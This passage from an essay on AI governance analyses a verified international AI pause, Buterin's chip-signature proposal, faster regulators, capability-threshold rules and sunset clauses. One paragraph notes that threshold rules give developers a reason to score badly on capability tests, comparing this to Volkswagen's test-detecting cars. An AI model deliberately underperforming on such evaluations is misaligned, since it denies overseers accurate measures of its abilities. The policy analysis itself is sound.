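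Halving the cost of inspections lets the agreement last until month 31.8, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. If a country needs two months to restart its own programme after discovering a cheater, the limit falls to month 10.9. It rises to month 25.5 if both countries also commit to the same safety research, which makes cooperation more valuable. Closely matched rivals have less time. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4 months to catch up, so no agreement is possible at the standard cost of inspections.

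These dates come from payoffs and costs that Gan chose for illustration, and some of his assumptions are generous. Inspectors never raise a false alarm, and inspections cost money but don't expose military secrets. Deterrence is also a low standard, since a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that rate to 10% at the start of the pause would cost each country 5.2, more than three times what it gains by cooperating.

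A higher risk of catastrophe can even weaken the agreement to pause. If racing carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, as in Gan's main scenario, a country that discovers a cheater would rather stay paused than join the race, so the cheater has no retaliation to fear. Safety research takes 6.1 months to make racing safe enough for the threat to join the race to be believable, and the agreement can then last only until month 10.4.

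The benefit of a pause depends heavily on what ends the danger. If both countries become safe once one of them builds AI better than human experts, a two-year pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 7%. If the other country's AI remains dangerous, the pause cuts the chance only from 99% to 79%.

In the model, the time for a response shrinks only because computing power grows, so a pause would last longer if it also stopped countries from adding chips. Buterin proposes a stronger measure, in which chips for large data centres would run only if they received signatures every week from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. By withholding the signatures, the bodies could cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so nobody could use them to switch off the chips of a single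 country.

But any one of the three bodies could stop the whole industry, which would give each of them enormous bargaining power. Chips made before the system existed would keep running, and so would any that a country made in secret. A limit on chips also would not stop researchers from finding ways to do more with the ones they have.

### Institutions that move faster

Existing governments could also shorten delays by having legislatures set a goal and letting a permanent regulator write and revise the detailed rules. A regulator might need six months to change a rule. A quantity that doubles every four months would grow less than threefold in that time, compared with about 860-fold in the time the European Union took to pass the AI Act.

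American drug control shows what delegation can achieve. Chemists had been altering the opioid fentanyl faster than officials could ban each new version. In 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration used an emergency power to temporarily ban all of fentanyl's close chemical relatives. Congress repeatedly extended the ban and made it permanent in 2025. Fewer new versions of fentanyl appeared after the ban, but opioids with a different structure, called nitazenes, spread in their place.

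Regulators with wide powers can become too close to the companies they regulate, and voters can't remove these regulators directly. Courts also limit what agencies may do. In 2024 the US Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws, which makes it harder for an agency to apply an old law to a new technology.

Legislators can also agree in advance on a rule that takes effect when a technology reaches a measurable threshold, but the rule can become outdated if they choose the wrong measure. A California AI bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Buterin calls this threshold "overfitted to the present-day situation", because the Chinese company DeepSeek soon trained a leading model for a reported $6 million. A rule that applied once a model could break into a well-defended test network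 would not have become outdated in this way.

Such a rule needs tests that keep up with the technology, and METR's tests already give unreliable results for the most capable models. The rule also gives companies a reason to score badly. Volkswagen programmed millions of diesel cars to recognize an emissions test and pollute less during it, and regulators exposed this only in 2015. Buterin adds that governments usually exempt their militaries from safety rules, although he thinks militaries are the most likely source of an AI disaster.

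Sunset clauses, which make a law expire unless legislators renew it, help with outdated rules and with emergency powers that outlast the emergency. But they can also leave a dangerous power in place or accidentally end a useful protection. The Patriot Act of 2001 gave 16 surveillance powers an expiry date, but Congress later made 14 of them permanent. In 2023, a programme that protected chemical plants from terrorists lapsed because Congress failed to renew it.

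Regulators could learn about problems sooner by working with developers from the start. The OECD's *Emerging technology governance* (2023) recommends influencing technologies during their design, and the think tank Demos Helsinki presents early experiments with developers as an answer to Collingridge's dilemma. However, this approach also makes regulators depend on the companies for information.

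AI could help officials check company reports, look for loopholes in a draft rule or search for undeclared data centres. It may also help people reach agreement. From 2015 Taiwan used Polis, a program that finds statements which opposing groups both support, to help decide how to regulate Uber. But regulators would probably have to buy their AI from the companies they regulate. Governments could also use software that checks companies for violations to check every citizen just as easily.

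### Speed, enforceability and abuse

| Proposal | How soon it could help | Who would enforce it | Main risk of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal surveillance and world government | After years of construction and probably decades of negotiation | A world authority, by force | Permanent tyranny |
| Reputational markets | After traders have built up a record | Suppliers and investors, as long as it pays them | Companies buy good scores or damage rivals' scores |
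| Defensive technology | Now for air filters, much later for some defences | Hardly anyone needs to, except to slow dangerous research | Shields and laboratory research that help an attacker |
| A verified pause on AI | As soon as the rivals agree, but perhaps for only a year or two | Each country, by threatening to resume | Inspectors spy, or one side cheats |
| Faster regulation | Within months, once a law allows it | Regulators and courts in one country | Companies influence regulators, or emergency powers become permanent |

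In these proposals, the risk of abuse tends to rise with the power to enforce. Only a world authority could reliably stop every individual and every state, but it is also the only proposed institution that could make a tyranny permanent. Air filters carry almost no risk of abuse, but they protect against only some diseases and do nothing about nuclear weapons or AI.

Several of the proposals would work better together. A pause is useful mainly for what people do during it, such as safety research or building defences. A regulator that already has the powers it needs could inspect data centres from the first day. If countries started this work only once the pause had begun, they might run out of time. Governments took about three years to negotiate the Non-Proliferation Treaty, nearly twice as long as the pause in Gan's main example.
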